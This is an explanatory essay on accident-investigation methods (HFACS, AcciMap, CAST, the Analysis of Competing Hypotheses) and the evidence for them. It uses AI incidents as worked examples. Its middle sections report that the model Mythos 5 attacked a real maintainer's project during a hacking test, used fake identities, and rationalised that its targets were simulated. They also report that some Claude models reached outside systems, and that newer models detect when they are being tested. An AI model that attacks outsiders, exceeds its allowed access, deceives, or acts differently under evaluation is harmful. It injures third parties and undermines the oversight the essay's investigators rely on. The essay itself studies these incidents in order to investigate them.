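A timeline depends on which records investigators search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems after a misconfiguration connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident was found only after staff assembled files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481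 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

The next step is to list the candidate causes. In the institute's most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to attack the project of a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. The model might have mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise, or it might have had enough information to recognise a real person and carried on regardless. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August the researchers could not say which. Evidence separates two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other, and the transcript did not settle the matter. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", but a model could produce that word through an honest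 mistake or as an excuse.

The contributing conditions were easier to find, because the institute had created most of them. It had turned off the safety filters and deliberately given the models internet access. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the tasks with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers had also not told the models to leave outsiders alone.

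An organisation can act before it knows the cause of an incident. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. These changes would limit the damage whichever explanation of the model's behaviour is right.

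### Knowing how it ended

Investigators start with one piece of information that nobody had at the time, which is the outcome. It affects their judgement in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate the chances of several possible endings. People who had been told that a particular ending occurred gave it a higher probability than people who had been told nothing, and were largely unaware that the information had influenced them. Hindsight bias affects investigators when they build a timeline of an incident, because a warning that looked like one of fifty routine messages at the time now stands out.

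In the next stage, investigators assess people's decisions, and outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

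Both biases could easily affect how people judge the institute's decision not to warn the models against manipulating people. The decision looks careless now. Cyber Daily quotes the institute's explanation that it had not been clear "that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. To assess that fairly, a reviewer would need to know what earlier models had done in similar tests, and ideally would form a view before reading about the attack. Investigators seldom hide the outcome from even one reviewer, although doing so takes little effort and the anaesthetists' results suggest that it could change the verdict.

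### What the main methods ask for

Root cause analysis covers several procedures. In the simplest, the investigator asks "why?" repeatedly until reaching a cause that somebody can fix. In the false gun alarm over a student's bag of chips near Baltimore, for example, armed officers came because an alert reached them, and the false alert got that far because no human check stopped it. The method is quick and easy to teach, but it traces one line of causes when an event may have had several, and where it stops depends heavily on the investigator.

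The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) instead gives the investigator a fixed list of categories under four headings: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for American naval aviation from the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents happen when weaknesses at several levels of an organisation coincide. An investigator of the Baltimore case would have to consider all four headings, and would find it hard to end the analysis at the detector. Because HFACS is a taxonomy, an organisation can count how often each category appears across hundreds of accidents, but these counts have the same weaknesses as those in AI incident databases.

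The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised AcciMap, a layered diagram of an incident. Government is at the top, followed by regulators, the company, its managers, its staff, and the physical events. Arrows connect each decision or condition to what it led to. An AcciMap can therefore show how a procurement rule shaped a school's choice of detector, an influence that has no obvious place in HFACS. The original version has no list of categories, so two investigators may fill in the layers quite differently.

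Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, started from a different theory. In her Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), safety is a matter of control. Accidents happen when the people and machines that are supposed to keep a process within safe limits fail to do so, even if no single part breaks. Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the procedure for applying this to an accident:

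1. Identify the hazard and the safety limits that the system broke.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each controller, work out what it did, what information it had, and why its action made sense at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or two controllers with conflicting aims.
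5. Recommend changes.

An analyst applying CAST to the Baltimore case would treat the officers as controllers acting on a mistaken belief about the situation, and ask what feedback could have corrected it before they arrived. The third step is meant to guard against hindsight. CAST also suits AI incidents because a model that works exactly as designed can still cause harm when the people around it expect it to behave differently, and an analyst looking for a broken component may miss this.

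### Do different investigators find the same causes?

HFACS has the most evidence, but the findings conflict. In *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, Olsen and Shorrock (2010) ran three field studies of the Australian Defence Force's version at an air traffic control unit. In one, many coders classified the same two incidents. In another, a single coder reclassified a large set of incidents, and the researchers compared the results with the original analysts' choices. In the last, four people recoded incidents many months after first coding them, to see whether their choices matched. Agreement was low in all three studies, for both broad and detailed categories. Participants also doubted that anyone could use the system consistently.

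Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a review of the published reliability studies. They concluded that most of the studies had found acceptable agreement. Two of the three reviewers had invented the system, which is a reason for some caution but not for dismissing the result. The difference in results may come partly from the setting, because trained researchers who code finished accident reports have clearer material than controllers who classify their own unit's incidents. An AI company that asks its engineers to classify incidents between other tasks would be closer to the Australian case.

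Far fewer studies have measured agreement for AcciMap or STAMP. *Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) applied AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to one accident, the drowning of six students and their teacher in a New Zealand gorge. The three analyses differed in content and comprehensiveness. Since the same team did all three, the differences came largely from the methods. An investigator's choice of method therefore affects the findings. The comparison could not show which analysis was most accurate, because nobody knows all the causes of such an accident.

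A laboratory can confirm that a crack in a turbine blade caused a failure, but there is no equivalent test for a cause such as "inadequate supervision". Researchers throughout this literature therefore rely on agreement among analysts.

### Does root cause analysis prevent repeats?

Another way to judge a method is by whether the same kind of incident happens again. Hospitals have used root cause analysis widely for more than two decades, so they should have evidence of this. Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety*. Only two showed, to some extent, that the analyses had made patients safer. Ten found that the method's main weakness was its recommendations.

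In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues reviewed 302 analyses that one American academic hospital had carried out over eight years. The investigating teams proposed 731 solutions across 106 of these analyses. The most common were training (20%), process changes (about 20%) and reinforcing existing policy (15%). Several types of event kept recurring despite repeated analyses.

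This is weak evidence that the method fails, because the hospital had no comparison group and events might have recurred more often without the analyses. It does show that a team can find a cause without fixing it. For example, a team can correctly establish that a nurse misread a label and then recommend only a reminder to read labels carefully. The equivalent after an AI incident would be to add a line to the model's instructions and leave its internet access unchanged.

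### Language models with a library of techniques

The largest recent test of structured techniques on accident material used language models as the investigators. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HypoArena from 988 documents by human experts, including 103 official American reports on transport and chemical accidents and 146 post-mortems of IT failures. The rest came from finance and three fields of science. Software removed the conclusions and explicit statements about cause from each document. The models then had to propose explanations worth investigating, with evidence for each. They gave a single hypothesis in the scientific fields, but could give as many as they liked for accidents and IT failures.

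Fifteen models did this twice, once answering directly and once with the option to choose from 12 structured techniques, including brainstorming, chronologies and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Each technique's output fed into the next. Another language model, seed-2.0-pro, picked the better answer in each pair. It judged every pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. A statistical model turned the wins and losses into ratings like those used in chess.

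The techniques helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. Without the techniques, about 340 points separated the best model from the worst. The size of the effect was almost unrelated to how good a model was at the start (rank correlation −0.10), so a team could not have used a model's general ability to predict whether the techniques would help it.

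However, these averages cover six fields with very different results. Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 came from the scientific cases, and it lost only 9 points on accidents. Across all 15 models, the detailed results were better with the techniques for accidents and IT failures, but worse for biomedicine.

Zhong and colleagues also had the judge score each answer separately from 1 to 5 on criteria such as grounding in the facts and breadth. The two ways of judging gave very different impressions of the same answers:

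| Type of case | Models that did better with the techniques, judged in pairs | Models that did better with the techniques, scored from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 12 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| IT failures | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Biomedicine | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The pairwise results support recommending the techniques to engineers who investigate outages, but the scores support advising against them. Zhong and colleagues prefer the pairwise results because the scores bunch together near the top. In the scientific fields, at least 95% were 4 or higher. A judge apparently rates one answer above another more readily than it rates any answer as bad. Many of the score differences behind the table are only a few hundredths of a point, and the bunching is a good reason to distrust differences that small, but it does not show that the pairwise judgements are right.

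Neither column measures accuracy, because the judge never checked whether a model's list contained the cause that the official investigators had found. Zhong and colleagues also entered the hypotheses from the original documents as an anonymous competitor. These came eighth out of 31 entries in pairwise judging, but first when the judge gave scores. In pairwise judging, the judge may have preferred several models' guesses to the investigators' findings because they were more imaginative or more fluently written. The judge may also have been right, since the official report is not the only reasonable reading of incomplete evidence.

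The judge agreed closely with human experts on 1,500 comparisons (a rank correlation of 0.98). But the experts came from biomedicine, finance and social science, and agreement was much weaker in biomedicine than in finance. There is no comparable human check for accident cases.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that "candidate compression" may be one reason the techniques sometimes backfired. In several of the logs they read, a model worked out a wide range of explanations in the intermediate steps and then submitted only a few. For example, a model investigating a chemical fire might consider a faulty valve, a mislabelled drum and a software update, but report only the valve. If the drum was to blame, the report would omit the correct cause even though the model had considered it. Zhong and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Human teams could easily check for it by comparing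 the hypotheses in their working notes with those in the final report.

Two features of the design limit what we can learn from the study about accidents. The models using techniques worked in several rounds, while the others answered in a single pass, so any gain could have come from the extra rounds. The reports also still reflect hindsight after their conclusions are removed, because the original investigators chose which facts to include after they had decided what mattered. The cases are therefore probably tidier than the evidence at a real accident site.

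### Replaying an incident

Investigators of an AI incident can nearly recreate the moment before it. They can restart the same version of the model from the same text as often as they like, change one factor, and count how often the behaviour recurs. Investigators of a plane crash can put another crew in a simulator, but they cannot return the original crew to the moment before the accident.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) did this for the institute's July incident. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an AI agent's earlier work into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before Mythos 5 acted against the maintainer. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet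 was real. From each version, they either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation. A simulator without internet access generated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

Each model ran 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from no clarifications to all 16, for 225 runs per model. Another model, Claude Opus 5, classified the behaviour. "Continuing the attack" included preparing for an attack.

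#### What they found

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every run. This is strong evidence that a lack of information was not the only cause of the attack. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when questioned, they said an attack would cause real harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

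The gap between what models say and what they do depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only three models clearly showed the gap, and Mythos 5 was still one of them.

The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those attacks worrying, but the other 22 runs matter just as much. The prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, while sixteen facts about the target had made no difference to it. That supports the view that the missing instruction was an important contributing condition in July. With only 25 runs, the true rate after a prohibition could be from about 3% to 31%. It might also be lower if the instruction came from the user, as it normally would,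 rather than from a summary.

The researchers collected 15 kinds of argument, all of which they judged clearly invalid, that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project meant for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file does not help distinguish a real maintainer from a simulated one. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a general lack of ability does not explain the pattern. The researchers conclude that it probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", which in a human analyst would be close to confirmation bias.

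The researchers knew from the start that the maintainer was real, so hindsight bias could have made the arguments look worse than they were. To guard against this, they published each type of argument with an example and their reason for rejecting it. Most of the rejections are justified. For example, one rejected argument was that the date was 2026, which was the actual year.

The team ran a second experiment to check whether the incident was specific to one transcript. They placed eight models in 100 invented hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, four others in 8% or fewer, and the remaining two in none. The behaviour was therefore not confined to one test or one developer.

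#### What replay left open

In all their replays, including those without added clarifications, the researchers replaced misleading language in the original July summary with neutral wording. The summary had described real people as a "persona" and parts of the real environment as a "sim". The attacks continued, so the misleading language was not necessary for them. But the experiments cannot show how much it contributed to the original decision.

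They also varied the information about the target more than the test itself. All the models ran with their safety filters off, and the main replays resumed the same task after a long series of failures. So the study provides little evidence about how much the missing solution mattered, although the institute had named it as a contributing condition in August. A natural next experiment would be to run the same summary with a solvable task.

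A more general problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the main replay analysis for this reason. In the 100 exercises, 89% of its runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. Such statements were less common in other models' runs. Evidence about what a model "thought" also comes from its own written reasoning and answers, which nobody can verify independently.

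Awareness of being tested makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. In the 100 exercises, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. The institute and Anthropic disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In simulations by Anthropic that eWeek describes, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for the earlier Mythos model.

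Finally, replay can show what triggers a behaviour without showing where the tendency came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was faulty, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic has that access, which is one reason its own investigation matters.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events from the developer's side. It reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It examines the main transcript closely and then turns to the other eight. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which is a stronger description than an honest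 mistake about who was real.

The two investigations are not fully independent. The institute designed the test that went wrong, Anthropic built the model, and the teams discussed their findings as they worked. Each also has an interest in how blame is divided between the test and the model. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an outside review, which could be a more useful check if METR lists possible causes itself before reading the two reports.

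### Proposals for incidents involving AI agents

Investigators will need procedures for agents that act without constant supervision, and researchers have begun to propose them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from its surroundings, such as malicious text on a web page. Cognitive factors are errors in the agent's own processing, such as misunderstanding a request. The July incident had plausible causes in all three groups. The paper also lists records that companies should keep for investigators, including activity logs and details of the tools an agent used. Keeping these records is sensible whether or not the categories are useful, since nobody could have replayed the July incident without a transcript. But the paper does not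 test whether investigators who use the framework agree with one another or find the right cause.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested narrower methods for locating errors, using logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Human annotators marked which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error, meaning the one whose correction would have made the task succeed. Language models then tried to identify both from the logs. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Going through the log one step at a time, the more structured procedure, worked best for finding the step, but reading the whole log at once generally worked best for finding the agent. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do considerably better.

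The answer key in that study was still human opinion. *AgenTracer* (2025) gets closer to ground truth by planting errors in runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and by replaying failed runs with individual steps corrected. A small model trained on the resulting cases outperformed much larger commercial models at locating errors. Planted errors are probably simpler than those behind real incidents, but researchers could use them to test the accident methods directly. They could run a controlled trial of CAST or HFACS on agent failures with planted causes and count how many investigators find those causes.

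## Weighing rival explanations with the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a matrix technique that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, is a procedure for deciding which of an incident's possible causes the evidence favours. Researchers have tested it repeatedly since 2000, mostly on invented cases. People who used ACH were generally no more accurate and no less biased than people who worked without it.

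### The eight steps

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter of his 1999 book that introduces the method, Heuer gives these steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and rate how consistent it is with each hypothesis.
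4. Revise the matrix. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future developments that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

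Heuer considered the third step the most important. In it, analysts rate each item of evidence against every hypothesis and see that much of the evidence for their favoured explanation also fits the others. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Evidence is "diagnostic" when it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses.

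He also warns against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it yet. Deception is his main example, since a well-planned deception leaves little evidence. An incident analyst could likewise keep open the possibility that someone had edited the logs.

The question of why Mythos 5 attacked an outside maintainer's project in the July 2026 hacking test shows how the matrix works. A much simplified version might look like this:

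| Evidence | Mistake: the model attacked only because it took the maintainer for a fictional character | Disregard: the model would have attacked someone it knew to be real |
|---|---|---|
| It called its targets "personas" | Consistent | Consistent |
| The testers had not told it to leave outsiders alone | Consistent | Consistent |
| In replays, it kept attacking after 16 clarifications about the maintainer and the internet | Very inconsistent | Consistent |

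The top two rows fit both hypotheses, so an analyst would probably delete them in step 4. The conclusion would then depend entirely on the replays. In step 6, the analyst would ask whether Mythos 5 might have recognised the replays as simulations, which would weaken the only evidence against a mistake.

The second column includes the word "only" because ACH needs hypotheses that exclude one another. Without that word, both hypotheses could be true, because the model could have been mistaken about the maintainer and also willing to attack a real person. This difficulty is common because incidents often have several causes. An analyst who enters "missing instruction" and "faulty training" as rivals will end up rejecting one of them, even though both may have contributed.

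### What the scoring rule leaves out

In Heuer's original version, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely one. He called this only a rough ranking because some evidence matters more than the rest. He told analysts, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," and expected them to overrule the ranking when they had good reason.

Later versions of ACH calculate the ranking from numerical ratings. The analyst rates each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) for each hypothesis, then adds up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues show that this can favor the hypothesis with less support. Suppose five items have ratings of {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} for hypothesis A and {0, 0, 1, 0, −1} for hypothesis B. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher, even though four items strongly support A and only one weakly supports B.

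Heuer gave little weight to support because analysts can easily list plenty of evidence that fits their favourite hypothesis, and much of it will fit the others equally well. That is a reason to compare how well each item fits the different hypotheses, but the rule discards even evidence that fits one hypothesis far better than another.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this comparison directly. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an item of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

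odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × the likelihood ratio of each item

To apply it to the example, we have to turn the ratings into probabilities. Suppose +2 means the analyst would expect to see the item 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true, +1 means 70%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 30% and −2 means 10%.

| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
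| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33 |
| **Result** | **ACH score −2** | **ACH score −1** | **Product ≈ 2.5** |

If A and B were equally probable at the start, A is now 2.5 times as probable as B, or about 71% against 29%, but an analyst following ACH would choose B.

B could still be the better answer, for reasons the ACH score does not capture. One is the base rate, meaning how common each kind of explanation is before considering the evidence, which ACH has no step for including. If causes like A are a fifth as common as causes like B, the odds of A over B fall from 2.5 to 0.5, and B becomes twice as probable as A.

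Another is dependence between items. Suppose items 1, 2 and 4 are news stories that repeat the same witness's account. They should count as one item, not three, which brings the odds down to about 0.8 and puts B slightly ahead. Analysts who work from press coverage of AI incidents will often face this problem.

A third is the strength of the contrary evidence. If item 5 would appear only 1% of the time under A, B becomes four times as probable as A despite A's support. Heuer was thinking of cases like this when he wrote that a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can refute a universal claim such as "all swans are white" with one counterexample but can never prove it. A single contrary item rarely refutes an explanation of a particular event,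 because the item may be mistaken or merely surprising.

The rule can also lead analysts who hardly disagree about the evidence to different conclusions, depending on how readily they use the strongest rating. In another example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts agree that five items count mildly against A, for a score of −5, and that three items count more heavily against B. The first analyst rates all three of those items −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, for a tie at −5. The third uses −2 very sparingly, gives B a total of −3, and so prefers B.

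### The experiment with 50 analysts

The most informative test of ACH is the British experiment in which 50 intelligence analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a detainee belonged to. In separate papers on this experiment, Mandel and colleagues studied the analysts' final probabilities, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, studied the analysts' written working.

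The two most probable tribes are simple to compare. The Conda were 30% of the population and the Dengo 45%. Of the detainee's 12 traits, four were equally common in both tribes and six cancelled one another out. For example, speaking Zimban tripled the odds of Conda over Dengo, and having no political affiliation cut them to a third. The other two traits, traditional clothing and skin colour, each favoured the Conda by 1.5 to 1. Together they favoured the Conda by 2.25 to 1, which outweighed the Dengo's larger population and left final odds of 1.5 to 1 for the Conda, or a probability of 46% for the Conda and 31% for the Dengo.

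Base rates mattered even more for the Acanda. The traits alone matched this tribe slightly better than any other, and an analyst who ignored population size would have given it a probability of about 36%. But the Acanda were only 5% of the population, so the correct probability was 8%.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
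| Correlation between the analysts' ratings of each trait's usefulness and its true diagnostic value | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a final conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

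(Some of the analysts without ACH left too little working for the researchers to code, so the totals vary.)

The difference in error was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. The experiment therefore did not show that ACH does harm, but a large benefit on this task is unlikely. Neither group ranked the tribes well. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it.

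Most of ACH's apparent disadvantage came from the inflated totals. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15, and the gap between the groups almost disappeared. (Averaging several analysts' estimates reduced the error further.)

With or without ACH, the typical analyst did worse than two simple benchmarks. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of about 13 points. Copying the four population shares from the first paragraph of the instructions would have reduced that to about 10.

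#### Better ratings, no better answers

ACH did help with one thing. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which traits distinguished the tribes, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.17 for those who didn't. This is the largest effect in the experiment and the clearest sign that the matrix can focus attention on diagnostic evidence, as Heuer intended.

However, it did not lead to better conclusions. Analysts without ACH who rated the traits well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but this relationship almost disappeared among analysts with ACH. Mandel and colleagues had not predicted this result and want someone to replicate it. They suggest that ACH makes people assess evidence row by row and then gives them a poor rule for combining the results.

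The task supports that explanation. Suppose an analyst follows the rule perfectly, marking a trait as inconsistent whenever fewer than half of a tribe's members would match the detainee. The Acanda, Bango and Conda each get five minuses and the Dengo get seven. Doubling the minus for matches of 10% or less changes the scores to seven, seven, seven and nine. The most probable tribe then ties with the two least probable ones, and the second most probable comes last. Other cut-offs would give other results, but rounding probabilities to a few categories makes ties more likely. Among the actual analysts, 20 of the 25 with ACH ranked at least two tribes equally, compared with 3 of the 16 without it.

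#### What the analysts actually did

Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 trained analysts relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as their training required. Another 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence. This was arguably an improvement on the method, but it means the experiment tested what people do after half a day of ACH training, not strict ACH.

How well ACH works as staff use it is probably more useful to know than how well the official version works, because an organisation that adopts ACH will get the version its staff use. Other evidence suggests that staff often resist the official one. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which army intelligence officers avoided using ACH despite training and repeated instructions. Even official guidance departs from the method by counting supporting evidence. A 2013 UK Ministry of Defence handbook has analysts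 score each item of evidence from 0 to 4 for how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores.

Only 3 of the 25 analysts with ACH used the population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 without it, even though both groups had the shares in their instructions. This is probably because ACH has rows for evidence about the detainee but no obvious place for a fact about the population. People filling in a form tend to leave out whatever has no field. An incident template without a field for how often a type of failure happens could easily have the same effect.

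ACH is supposed to make reasoning more consistent, but only one of the 25 analysts who used it applied the rating scale consistently across all the evidence, compared with four of the nine analysts without it whose scoring the researchers could check. Across both groups, four of the five consistent analysts chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 inconsistent ones. Five people are too few to show that consistency improves accuracy, though the idea is plausible.

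### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer mainly wanted to stop analysts from favouring the hypothesis they already held. The detainee task gave participants no reason to hold one beforehand, so it might not have revealed this benefit. Other experiments have tested for it more directly.

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, reported the earliest test of ACH in a January 2000 paper. He measured whether intelligence analysts reached correct answers more often with ACH than with less formal approaches. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he found a significant advantage for ACH, but *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports that ACH helped the analysts solve one problem and not another. Both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence. This mixed result is still the best experimental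 support for the claim that ACH leads to correct answers.

#### The battleship explosion

Cheikes and colleagues wanted a task closer to real analysis, so they used the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. They offered three possible causes: a crew member rammed the powder bags too hard, friction produced a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. They emailed 24 employees of a research company 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. The early rounds favoured the ramming and sabotage theories, and the later ones contained evidence against them. Twelve people rated each item in an ACH matrix as they read it, while the other twelve filled in the matrix after reading all the evidence.

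Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not measure accuracy. It measured whether people who already believed a hypothesis gave higher ratings to new evidence for it, and they did. The correlation between prior confidence and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, but the difference was not significant. People rarely mistook contrary evidence for support, but they gave more weight to evidence that favored the hypothesis they already believed.

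The result changed when the researchers divided people by experience. Among those who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, a difference that was not significant. The finding for inexperienced people compares only seven individuals with five, and the statistical test treated their 108 correlated data points as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. If it holds, it could be encouraging for AI companies, because many of the people who investigate AI incidents are engineers with no training in analysis.

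ACH users' errors with irrelevant evidence were also more balanced, though no less frequent. When people without ACH read meaning into items that had no bearing on a hypothesis, they treated the items as support in 61 of 78 cases. With ACH, the figure was 53 of 101.

The same experiment appeared again in 2008 with Lehner as first author, and later papers usually cite that version. Both versions report on the same 24 people, so they count as one study.

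#### Students, lawyers and Dutch analysts

Later experiments have mostly found no reduction in bias. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that in a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith, which used an intelligence scenario, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on its place in the sequence.

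In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Half learned about ACH and half got general information about biases. Each student could then ask 6 questions from a list of 24. Twelve of the listed questions would produce evidence against the suspect and twelve would produce evidence in the suspect's favour. Both groups preferred the questions that might clear the suspect, although a biased student would be expected to look mainly for evidence of guilt. The two groups also gave similar estimates of guilt.

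The study had little bias for ACH to remove, so it is weak evidence that ACH doesn't work. It is better evidence about whether people use the method. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100.

Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested the layout of the matrix in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. They showed 161 students and staff at a British university two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, with the consistency ratings already filled in. Hypothesis A had more support than B but also much more evidence against it. Participants who looked only at support would choose A, while those who also considered the contrary evidence should choose B.

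With the standard ACH layout, which puts hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, 61.8% of people chose A. When the researchers swapped the rows and columns, 39.2% did. Among people who read the same information as text, 67.3% chose A. The researchers think the swapped version is easier because people can read everything about one hypothesis along a single line, instead of comparing the hypotheses on each item of evidence.

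An organisation could adopt the swapped layout at no cost, but the result needs replication. The study compared the strategies on just one task, and its participants had an average age of 20. The versions of that task printed in the paper also differ slightly. In the swapped matrix, one item supports B more strongly than in the other matrix, and another counts against B instead of being irrelevant to it. If participants saw those versions, the layout may not explain the whole difference in results.

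The same paper reports a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, all of whom saw the standard layout. Two tasks together showed how each person combined the evidence. Most (66.1%) balanced supporting evidence against contrary evidence, 19.4% relied on supporting evidence alone, and 14.5% used contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. When the researchers revealed that the evidence for the leading hypothesis came from less credible sources, 98% of those who balanced the evidence switched to the other hypothesis. Only three of the nine people who used contrary evidence alone switched, but that group was small.

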